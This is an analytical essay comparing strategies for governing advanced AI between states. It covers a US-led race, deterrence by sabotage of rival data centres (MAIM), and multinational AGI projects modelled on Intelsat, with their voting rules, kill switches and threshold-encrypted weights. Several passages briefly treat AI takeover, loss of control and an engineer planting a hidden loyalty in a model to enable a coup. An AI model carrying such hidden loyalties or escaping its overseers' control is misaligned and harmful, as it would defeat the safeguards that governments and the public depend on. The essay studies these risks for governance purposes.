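Aschenbrenner takes the problem seriously but thinks a government is the safest place for this power. He points out that the American armed forces could already seize control of the country, and that laws, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders have prevented it for centuries. AI companies' special governance arrangements, he says, failed the first time anyone tested them. His argument is reasonable if the alternative is a chief executive with the equivalent of a private nuclear arsenal.

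However, Amodei's own description of AI-powered dictatorship weakens this defence. A dictator with robot soldiers would no longer have to fear a mutiny, and neither would an American president who had them. Generals' refusal to follow illegal orders is a protection only while the government needs generals. Amodei acknowledges this weakness, noting that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around the usual safeguards.

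Developers could reduce this danger by building military AI that puts the constitution above its operators' orders, and governments could do so by requiring several independent people to approve its use. Both safeguards would take time and public scrutiny, which a race leaves little room for. A country that won narrowly might never have built them, and its leaders would then have little reason to add them.

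### What the other countries would be accepting

Under Aschenbrenner's deal, other countries would depend on an American promise not to interfere in their affairs, and a later president might want to break that promise. China would have the most reason to refuse the deal, since it would give up its only chance of equality in exchange for a promise it could not enforce.

America's allies would be in a better position, but only for a while. Before the project succeeds, they could demand a real share of control over it, because the United States needs their part of the chip supply chain. If AI and robots later allowed the United States to make everything itself, the allies would lose that bargaining power. A coalition that wanted to avoid domination by its strongest member would have to settle who controls the system before building it.

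The timing of the offer is also a problem. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make it when American victory is certain, partly to prevent a desperate attack. But China could see that moment coming, and he expects each side to have a strong incentive to disable the other's data centres before falling too far behind.

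## Deterring a bid for dominance with the threat of sabotage

Aschenbrenner treats a rival's incentive to attack American data centres as an obstacle to winning, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use that incentive to stop any country from winning. In their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that any state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

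The strategy combines this deterrent with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Under the strategy, the United States and China could compete hard in AI as long as neither tried to overpower the other.

They foresee a series of escalating responses. States would begin by spying on each other's projects, then secretly interfere with training. If that failed, they would move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. The final step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder responses gives the other side a chance to back down.

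### Why its authors think the threat already exists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because these states have both the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. The rival could use superintelligence to dominate them, or lose control of it and destroy them, so they have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

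Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and their chips come through a fragile supply chain. Protecting all this from sabotage would take a lot of time and effort and slow the project down. Intelligence agencies can also begin without a new theory of superintelligence, because their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

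Nobody seems to be carrying out the threat, which is odd if it is so natural. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why states have not yet used threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. Perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence to justify the risk. If so, MAIM is a forecast of how governments will behave in a situation they have never faced.

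*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to happen anyway and want governments to make it more predictable. States would tell each other which developments they could not accept and how they would respond. They would avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that rivals might read as preparation for a bid for dominance, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In time, inspections and chips that report their location could replace much of the spying on rivals' projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors think wary governments would accept such an agreement because they could punish cheating themselves.

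MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

### Whether rivals can see the project

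A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a missile launch is easy to detect, but developers might hide AI training by spreading it across many sites or moving it underground. Even if the data centre is visible, outsiders may not be able to tell how dangerous its AI is. A foreign government would have to judge this from a distance, and Abecassis points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws. Abecassis adds that developers can make a finished model much more capable with further training and better tools.

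Inspections would help, and under MAIM the threat of sabotage is meant to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to respond unless it can see that a rival has crossed a line, and it needs inspections to see that.

Spies can provide a first look at a rival's AI work, so the problem is not completely circular. In a later review for IAPS, Delaney judges that American companies probably can't keep China from following their technical progress. He is less sure that Chinese leaders would understand what they learned. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than stealing its plans.

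MAIM therefore depends on laboratories that rivals can watch. IAPS suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to aim for the highest level of security, the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice. But the nonproliferation part of the strategy requires keeping models away from terrorists, so laboratories would need defences that stop criminals and still let in the best foreign spies. Those spies could also steal the models. A commenter who defended the plan under Wildeford and Delaney's article saw theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft may preserve the balance of power, but it also gives another government a system it could lose control of.

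### Whether they can agree on a line

Hendrycks proposes that states respond to an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. This is the most likely start of an intelligence explosion, and he expects it to take months and be noticeable.

Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. AI already helps with research and will take over more of it gradually, so rivals may be unable to identify the day the recursion begins. Abecassis thinks the line is also too late. If a recursion could produce a decisive advantage within days or weeks, rivals would have to notice it, agree on what it meant and act almost at once. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would have months or years under most projections.

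They also argue that a deterrent doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. IAPS points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

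Both examples concern obvious events, a national blackout and a drone crossing a border, whereas automated research may look much like ordinary computing from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, an early act of sabotage can show which activities a rival won't tolerate. But they also say that MAIM works even if the victim never learns who was responsible. An unexplained malfunction can slow a project down, but the project's leaders can't tell from it which of their activities a rival objected to.

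Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries could monitor these more easily and would have more time to act. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the aim would be to prevent its development altogether.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Even perfectly effective sabotage might not deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. A threatened state may as well go ahead and hope the sabotage fails.

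Sabotage might well fail. If a rival corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread across different sites and companies. Abecassis has taken part in exercises that simulate a race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but he has not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop development. He concludes that states would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

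But sabotage can preserve the balance of power just by delaying a project. IAPS counts it as effective if it delays American development by at least six months, which is close to the current American lead. A delay that long on one side would let the other catch up. If each side delayed the other equally, however, the gap would stay the same, and neither would be less likely to lose control of its AI unless it used the extra time for safety research.

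Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Such a state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, others would know that it was hostile.

This last inference is unreliable, because a state might also fortify its data centres because its rivals had threatened them. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a RAND study of preventive attack advises governments to make data centres dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that attacking them would achieve less. A government that followed this advice to avoid a war could look to its rivals like one preparing to dominate them.

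### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as proof that vague threats work, but it could also deter China from carrying out its own threat of sabotage.

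Washington could strengthen this effect deliberately. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the US would promise massive retaliation, fortify its data centres and hide how far its AI has progressed. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed lines.

Public opinion is another obstacle, since most people today see training an AI model as legitimate business and would be outraged by the bombing of a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject Rehman and his colleagues' description of the threat as unilateral and coercive, arguing that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. A government could accept this argument and still doubt that its rival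 would risk a war.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most detailed work on when states would take that risk. A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Clark reports that, in the RAND version of the study, whether a state attacks depends on how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well force would work, how much the attacker would lose by using it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to attack. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring sudden and lasting military superiority.

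Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* repeats this conclusion. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on the state that is behind to attack the one that is ahead.

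### When an attack would pay

Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends heavily on what a government believes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's sole control of superintelligence would do it 100 units of harm. Sabotage works half the time, and retaliation does 20 units of harm whether or not the sabotage works.

If the government thinks the rival has a 30 percent chance of success, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15. That is less than the 20 the government would lose to retaliation, so sabotage would leave it worse off. If it puts the rival's chance at 60 percent, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 30 and would leave it better off. The expected loss prevented equals the loss from retaliation when the rival's chance is 40 percent.

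In general, an attack pays when the rival's chance of success is greater than R/(sL), where R is the cost of retaliation, s is the chance that sabotage works and L is the loss if the rival succeeds. With L at 100, the rival's chance of success would have to exceed these levels:

| Cost of retaliation | Sabotage works 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 27% |
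| 40 | Never pays | 80% | 53% |

A state might tolerate a rival's AI project if it put the chance of superintelligence at 30 percent but attack the same project if it put the chance at 60 percent. Well-informed people disagree about superintelligence by far more than 30 points. An American president who believed that Beijing's estimate was 30 percent would feel safe, and would be surprised by an attack if the estimate was really 60 percent. AI companies add to this danger when they tell investors that superintelligence is close, because foreign governments hear them too.

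The same figures show why the threat might fail to deter. Suppose the leading state values success at 100, gives itself a 60 percent chance and must spend 10 on the project. Sabotage that works half the time reduces the project's expected value from 60 to 30, which is still three times its cost. Sabotage alone would have to work more than five times in six to make the project not worth pursuing. So the rival has good reason to attack and the leader has good reason to carry on, much as in Abecassis's exercises. Further punishment would change the leader's mind if it did the leader more than 20 worth of harm, but punishment that severe is the kind most likely to start a war.

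Fear of escalation, by contrast, weakens the threat of sabotage. If sabotage also carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from sabotage would rise by 50, to 70. Sabotage that works half the time can prevent an expected loss of at most 50, so the leader could ignore the threat even if its bid for dominance were otherwise certain to succeed.

### How likely it is to hold

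Delaney's review for IAPS puts rough probabilities on the argument, with China as the state that is behind. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay the United States by at least six months and, if it does, a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted.

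His figures also imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's sabotage takes effect and the United States doesn't back down. In some of these cases American developers would carry on in better-protected data centres, but others could end in war. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and he treats the steps as largely independent, even though China would be less likely to act if it expected Washington to escalate. They still show that MAIM could have a real influence on events without being a dependable safeguard.

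Whether that is worth the risk depends partly on how hard superintelligence is to control. Someone who thinks controlling it is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some strikes on data centres to get one. Someone who thinks the control problem is manageable, and that a nuclear war would be almost as bad as losing control, would rather avoid threats that could start a war.

### Reassurance and resilience

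A leading state can also make an attack less attractive by reducing what its rival expects to lose from being dominated. In the example, if the United States halved the harm that China expected from American dominance, from 100 to 50, the gain from sabotage at 60 percent would fall from 30 to 15, and an attack would no longer be worthwhile. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest think that complete reassurance would be very difficult but may be unnecessary. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would last, so modest promises could be enough to prevent an attack.

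Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued in 2025 that American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives reasons to take this seriously. A country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once it is vastly more powerful, and a government's intentions can change when its leaders change or as it gains power. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it no longer had to. Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make an attack on another country's survival difficult even for a government that wanted one, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour.

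Several RAND researchers prefer to reduce what an attack could achieve. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

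Resilience helped stabilise the Cold War because missiles that could survive an attack gave the enemy no reason to strike first. Resilient data centres should also be stabilising if a lead in AI brings only a temporary advantage. But if it brings lasting control over other countries, protecting data centres would mainly help the leader gain that control without being sabotaged. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, which Patell and Guest consider far from clear.

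### Whom the threat protects

Only a few states could sabotage a large American or Chinese project and survive the response. If MAIM worked perfectly, it would stop the United States and China from dominating each other, and perhaps stop either from dominating Russia, but it would not give countries like Brazil or Indonesia a deterrent of their own. The two leading powers could advance at the same pace, each gaining power over everyone else, without provoking sabotage from the other.

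Weaker countries would get some indirect protection from having two rival suppliers of advanced AI, because a country threatened by one could turn to the other. They would lose that protection if the two powers agreed on how to treat the rest. The nonproliferation part of the strategy gives the powers an opportunity to agree, since it envisages an American-led and a Chinese-led group of countries, each controlling access to chips and advanced models. The controls are meant for terrorists and rogue states, but Washington and Beijing would have great influence over which states counted as rogue. The arrangement would resemble the unequal bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

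This problem is worse if, as Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests, the most likely attacker is a state protecting its lead. General acceptance of sabotage would then help that state most, because it could disable a middle power's project in the name of stability and the middle power could not retaliate in kind.

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence is meant to give more countries a share of the deterrent. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few closely monitored sites and develop AI there. Member states would hold remote switches, and perhaps 30 percent of them acting together could shut the computers down. As a last resort, countries with suitable weapons could destroy a site on their own, so the sites would be far from cities. These powers are partly a defence against the organisation itself, in case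 one state or faction captured it. Over time, quotas would divide computing power more according to population and need.

Small countries would then have real power over the most advanced AI for the first time, and they could misuse it. A third of the members might threaten a shutdown to extract trade concessions, or shut the system down over a false alarm, although the proposal allows for a threshold above 50 percent. It would also be difficult to get the United States and China to join, since they own most of the computing power and would give up the most. Under the proposal, France, the United Kingdom, the European Union and other willing states would form a coalition early and announce what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. Of these, only France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, and Washington could doubt that either would risk war with its main ally over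 a data centre.

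## A joint AI project run by several governments

Governments race and threaten sabotage because each expects the others to have their own AI projects. Several governments could instead build the most advanced AI together, so that none of them owned it alone. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, and a worldwide cap on the compute that anyone could use to train a model. Others prefer the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of countries jointly fund and run. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defines this as pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project to make AI secure, safe and in the global interest.

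The most detailed version comes from Forethought, a research organisation that published a series of notes on the subject in January 2026. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became more powerful than any government. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes voting shares and a draft treaty. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

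### How the first project could become a world government

The project that builds the first AGI has to decide what the AGI should obey. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have the final say whenever the AGI's written principles were unclear or needed changing. The board would also control whatever the AGI went on to build, including superintelligence after a large intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks the project might then be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to. The project would in practice be a world government, even though nobody had planned one.

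Forethought calls the details speculative but thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely. Whether it would lead to world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project depends on outside suppliers.

The risk that an AI project ends up governing the world depends partly on who runs it. A company is the least likely to do so, because its home government can watch it and take it over. A government's own project faces no such check at home, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment unless they got access to the model. A consortium would be even harder to restrain, because its members might include every important chip supplier and many of the countries that would otherwise have objected. A joint project intended to prevent domination therefore makes it less likely that one country will control all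 the others, but more likely that the member countries will do so as a group.

### Who should run it

Forethought would rather have governments in charge than a company. A company's AGI might obey the chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Even if that didn't happen, the largest shareholders, a small part of society, would hold the power. Democratic government is at least a tested way of controlling political power. Forethought also expects a government to take over a private project eventually, and if it did so hastily, it would probably leave other countries out.

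An AI project run by several governments is better than one run by a single government because, if one member turns authoritarian, the others can resist it. But similar political movements often rise in several democracies at once, so the members might all turn authoritarian at the same time.

The more contentious recommendation is that only democracies should govern the project. Forethought argues that a global democracy would require the United States to give up too much power, so pushing for one might lead the country to build AGI alone. It also notes that moving from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from there to the world's 8 billion people increases it only 80-fold. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their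 country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a project.

Comparing multiples is a reasonable way to think about how many moral outlooks would influence the future, but it has little bearing on whether people outside the project would be safe. A group of democracies could mistreat the billions of people who had no vote in those countries, much as Britain and France ruled colonies while holding elections at home.

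Forethought wants each country in the project to have a fixed share of the votes. After AGI, a country might use digital citizens or artificial wombs to increase its population very quickly, so if every person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could seize power. Giving each country one vote instead would mean that about 100 small countries each had at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Weighting the countries' votes and then freezing the weights avoids both problems, but Forethought admits that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

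The arrangement should also be explicitly temporary, because designing a world government is very hard and people should be able to do it better later, with help from AGI. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Without these, they would have reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety in their own projects, or attack the data centres.

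Forethought holds these views weakly. It argues only that the prospect of a world government makes these features more desirable, and it leaves open whether they are desirable overall. MacAskill has since grown more doubtful about the idea. In a note to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), the forum version of his plan, he says he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

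### The precedent of Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat worked. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members put in capital, paid for the service and shared the returns, while COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

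Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the satellites, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but never below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 percent from other members, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. If talks on budgets, contracts or launches stayed deadlocked for 60 days, it needed only 8.5 percent from other members, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

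In return for these generous terms, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent ones later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent, regardless of how much the country used the system, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over the following years. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, but it later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

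Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share a strategic technology and then give up majority control on schedule. The United States had the money and the technology to build a satellite network alone, and no ally forced it to cooperate. It cooperated to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a network that mainly served rich ones.

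However, everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States accepted less influence later in exchange for control over the early decisions, when the choice of satellite type mattered most. With AGI, the leading country might expect to be far stronger by the time of the second negotiation. Forethought notes that this could make the United States less willing to accept such a trade. That strength would also leave the other countries with little to bargain with if the United States signed and then changed its mind.

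Armed forces also had separate satellites, so Intelsat never had to divide military power among its members. An AGI project could hardly avoid doing so, because a system able to do almost all human work could also plan a war.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip industry. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

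Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its permission. The draft treaty initially sets the limit at 10²⁷ calculations in total during training, and the project could change it. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the AI under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI at first, but MacAskill would accept that so the project could get far enough ahead to slow down or stop at dangerous moments. His reasoning resembles Aschenbrenner's, except that several governments would hold the lead.

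Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably didn't train models above the limit without permission and didn't attack members. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

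Half of the 10 percent would go to countries equally and half according to population. If every country qualified, India, with about 18 percent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 percent of the project's equity. That could be worth a great deal if AGI transformed the economy. But the members would decide which countries were in good standing, so India could lose its share in a vote where it had little or no say.

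### What the votes would decide

Suppose one member has 52 percent of the votes and four others have 12 percent each. Under simple majority, the large member decides everything alone, and the other four can't pass or block anything even when they all agree.

If decisions need two thirds of the votes, the large member needs two partners to pass a proposal, because it has only 64 percent with one and 76 percent with two. Any three small members can therefore block a proposal. But the large member keeps a veto, because the other four together have only 48 percent.

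MacAskill's plan also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, whatever their share of the votes. In the five-member example, four members must agree, so the large member needs three partners and any two small members can block a major decision.

The table also includes the Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power. The index is how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time in random order.

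| Rule | Partners the large member needs | Small members needed to block it | Large member's voting power | Each small member's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 | They can't | 100% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes | 2 | 3 | 60% | 10% |
| Two thirds of votes and of members | 3 | 2 | 40% | 15% |

The voting rule can greatly change the balance of power without changing any country's share. In MacAskill's plan, which has nine founding countries, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight for a major decision, and any four of them could block it. Major decisions include when to release a model and what principles it should follow.

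This second condition matters because the United States could otherwise come to control the required two thirds of the vote alone. Companies would hold equity without votes, and apparently so would non-members in good standing. If these non-voting shares reached 22 percent of the total, the American 52 percent would carry two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty at the end of the plan omits the second condition and requires only two thirds of the vote, so signing it as written could give the United States full control.

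A veto also helps members who prefer the status quo. If releasing a model requires a two-thirds vote, the rule restrains the large member, but if stopping a training run requires one, the large member can keep the run going by voting no. Forethought counts enforcing the project's agreements and changing the treaty as major decisions. The United States could therefore block any vote to enforce the agreement against itself, even though it is the member the others would have most reason to worry about.

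Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States has. These might include how much computing power to put into AI research and how soon to start the next training run, unless the project's safety policy covered them. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside the laboratory, before anyone asked for a vote on release.

### Data centres, weights and instructions

The board's votes matter only if the people running the machines obey them. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and an American company would probably do the work. If a president ordered the company to ignore the board, its employees would have to choose between obeying a treaty organisation and obeying the government that could arrest them.

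The US government's order barring foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models shows how much jurisdiction can matter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to the think tank Brookings, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies. A seat on a board might have let those allies object, but it wouldn't have kept the models running.

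MacAskill's plan includes two protections against an American takeover of the project. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founding members agreed.

A method called Shamir's secret sharing could keep the model encrypted until enough founders agree to unlock it. To require six of nine founders, the project would hide the decryption key in a curve that six points determine, and give each founder one point. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it. This protects a stored copy well, but a model normally has to be decrypted while it runs, so the method gives less protection against someone who controls the building where the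 chips are running it. Special hardware could help if every founder trusted its maker.

Kill switches are useful only if the host can't disconnect them or copy the model elsewhere first. They also let one nervous or hostile founder stop everyone's work. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches and suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its share. If the United States owned half, the others could halve the project's computing power by destroying theirs. That would slow a rogue host down, but the host would still have the AGI.

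Control over the AI's instructions may matter most in the long run. The draft treaty would let members forbid loyalty to a single country or person. But training turns written principles into behaviour only imperfectly, and an engineer could add a hidden loyalty that would make a snap coup possible. The smaller members would need their own experts in the training team, with access to the data and the power to test the finished model. Otherwise, other people would decide what the AI learned, regardless of the principles the smaller members had voted on.

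These practical powers can't replace votes entirely. Without an agreed definition of a violation, a founder with a kill switch wouldn't know when to use it, and the others might treat its use as an attack. But a state that hosts the machines and employs the engineers can usually do more with 40 percent of the votes than its partners can with the other 60 percent.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

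MacAskill would put development in one project and then restrain its strongest member. Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) instead proposes several independent, non-profit laboratories in a group of democracies, so that no single failure could be fatal. The laboratories would study how to make AI safe and build defensive AI to protect people from rogue systems. Governments would pay most of the cost but wouldn't run the laboratories, and the rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

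The laboratories would share their progress with one another and keep it secret from almost everyone else, since a rogue AI or a criminal could use published defences to plan an attack. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others could resist it with systems at least as capable. If one of the countries stopped being a democracy, the rest would have comparable AI and could maintain the balance of power. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. Bengio would link the organisation to an institution such as the United Nations, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries.

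This handles a takeover by one member better than a single project does, because the others don't have to shut down an AI in somebody else's data centre. But it depends on several good AIs being able to contain a bad one of similar ability. They might not be able to if attack turned out to be much easier than defence. An engineered virus, for example, could kill many people before any AI designed a vaccine. More laboratories also mean more places where a mistake could start or a spy could get in. And because the laboratories would share methods, a flaw in one system might well be present in all of them, which would reduce the protection gained from having several.

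Governments have begun to fund work that resembles parts of this proposal. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to Bengio's own non-profit laboratory, LawZero (2026), which is developing an AI that gives evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is paying C$150 million and Germany €100 million.

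On 2 December, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that a public consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, which will choose its own projects. The governments are considering giving it 100 million hours of chip time a year. That is about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly 1 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 if each chip matches an H100. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The initiative is an example of shared public ownership, but at this size it can't counterbalance the American companies.

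### A convention when the explosion begins

In another note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill suggests postponing most of the decisions. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI passed an agreed threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, using technical tests and economic indicators. During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and on the many other problems an intelligence explosion would bring, from new weapons to the ownership of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well.

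The timing makes sense because the danger would be obvious enough to get leaders' attention, but no country would yet be so far ahead that the others had lost all their leverage. A country with a lead of about six months would also lose little by pausing for one month. Delegates could use AI to help with drafting, and governments could prepare much of the text beforehand, as they often do for national constitutions.

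One month is still very short. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years from the law that created COMSAT, and the permanent ones took four years from the opening of talks, though they covered only satellites. At the convention, the United States would also be making promises just before it became able to break them. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could require all further development to take place in an international project. The second reply is better, but the convention would then still need something like his Intelsat plan, with its problems of hosting and enforcement.

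### A consortium as the new ruler

A joint project with enough power to stop any country from dominating the others could use that power to dominate them all. Even if its members voted honestly, they might exploit everyone else. MacAskill lists abuse of power, less innovation and bureaucratic incompetence among the disadvantages of such a project, and thinks incompetence could lead to an AI takeover.

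One reply is that an unrestrained winner may emerge even without a joint project, and that nine governments able to obstruct one another are safer than one president or chief executive. I think the comparison is right, but it depends on superintelligence giving whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. If rivals can catch up, as many analysts expect, a consortium with a legal monopoly might create a concentration of power that would not otherwise exist.

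Forethought's other safeguard is the time limit. The draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years could be far too long if AGI led to superintelligence within months, because the temporary board would then make the most important decisions. A shorter deadline would help only if the members could still enforce it.

The project could also hold a narrower monopoly. Another note in the Forethought series argues for limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while leaving others free to develop helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill isn't sure that developers can separate the two.

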